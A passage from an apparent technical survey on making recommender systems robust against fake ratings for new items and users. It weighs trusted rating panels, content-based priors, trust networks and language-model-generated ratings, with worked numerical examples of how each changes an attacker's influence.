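Users with short histories are also likely to get weaker guarantees. The neighbours or item vectors used for recommendations change from sample to sample, and if a user has rated only three films, those ratings do little to keep the result stable. The votes then scatter, but the theorem's guarantee depends on votes concentrating on a few items. We can't tell from the published tests how serious this is, because they used MovieLens data and averaged the results over all users.

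### Trusted ratings for new items

Shams and Leith proposed that operators collect a new item's first ratings from trusted or randomly chosen people, rather than from whoever signs up. In the one-number formula with $\lambda=1$, five fake ratings two stars above the prediction raise an item with no other ratings by 1.67 stars. With 20 trusted ratings, the rise is 0.38 stars, and with 100 it is 0.09.

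Those figures are based on the assumption that the trusted raters share the tastes of the people who might like the item. A panel of only film critics could leave other audiences vulnerable to fake ratings.

Covering every group takes a lot of ratings. If each title needed 25 ratings from each of four groups, the 10,843 titles in the Amazon Instant Video dataset would need almost 1.1 million ratings, 22 times as many as the dataset contains.

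Relying on trusted ratings also gives attackers a reason to target the panel that supplies them. If one of 20 panel members takes a bribe and gives five stars instead of three, the prediction rises by about 0.1 stars. An attacker who controlled half the panel could raise the prediction by almost a full star.

### Descriptions, images and personal details

A recommender can use an item's content as evidence about it when nobody has rated it. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) gives the example of a new DVD rental service with almost no users, which could use its catalogue or another service's purchase records to work out which films are similar. *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2012) describes "filterbots", artificial users or items with fixed characteristics. An action-film bot, for example, can provide recommendations for someone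 who has liked only one or two action films.

In matrix factorisation, the penalty normally pulls a new film's predicted ratings toward an average. A system can instead pull them toward an estimate based on the film's genre, cast and description, which should be more accurate if the description is honest. Like the ordinary penalty, this reduces the influence of fake ratings, but also of honest ratings that disagree with the estimate.

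Item descriptions can also mislead a recommender, because sellers usually write their own. Wang and colleagues list extra attributes, text and images as ways to make recommenders more robust, but they also note that attackers sometimes alter item features. On a news site, someone might change the key phrases or pictures in a story to get it in front of particular readers. A 2021 paper by Liu and Larson covers attacks on recommenders that use images to deal with cold start. The danger is greatest for a new item, because there are few ratings to weigh against what its owner supplies.

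Information about users can help newcomers in the same way. *Trust-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Duricic, Kowald and colleagues, 2018) used trust links on Epinions to find similar users. Its similarity measure, regular equivalence, can match two people who have similar positions in the trust network even if they do not trust the same individuals. This method gave cold-start users more accurate recommendations than related methods did. But attackers can create trust links between their own accounts and invent an age, a location or a list of interests.

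Text about items can also help a system judge accounts. Zhang and colleagues' comparison on MIND included a defence that uses a language model to identify likely fake users and reduce their influence during training. Its supervised training used examples of attacks with random fillers. Against that kind of attack on matrix factorisation, it held the hit ratio to 0.020%, better than VAT's 0.026%. It did worse than VAT against an attack with popular fillers, where the hit ratio was 0.083%, compared with 0.032% for VAT.

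### Ratings written by a model

Some systems fill the empty cells in the ratings table with invented ratings before training. *Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* describes an early version, in which a classifier predicts "pseudo" ratings from an item's content. A language model could also produce these ratings. It would read a person's short history and an item's description, then estimate how that person would rate the item.

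Generated ratings dilute fake ratings as much as the same number of extra genuine ratings would. Suppose a film has five genuine ratings that average 3 stars, and the system adds 50 generated ones with the same average. With $\lambda=1$, five fake five-star ratings then raise the prediction by 0.16 stars, compared with 0.91 without the generated ratings.

The drawback is that the generated ratings can all be wrong in the same direction. If five genuine viewers gave the film 5 stars and the 50 generated ratings averaged 3, the prediction would be only 3.18, because the model's guesses would outweigh the ratings from people who had seen the film. Giving generated ratings less weight would reduce this problem but also weaken the protection against fake ratings.

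A seller could also exploit the shared source by rewording the film's description. If the new wording raised each generated rating by half a star, the film's predicted rating would rise by about 0.45 stars without any fake accounts. Yang and colleagues' 2026 detector targets this kind of rewording.

Generated ratings may also help fake accounts blend in. An operator who can't tell newcomers from fakes would have to add generated ratings to the short histories of both. A fake account that had rated only its target would then receive plausible filler ratings from the system.
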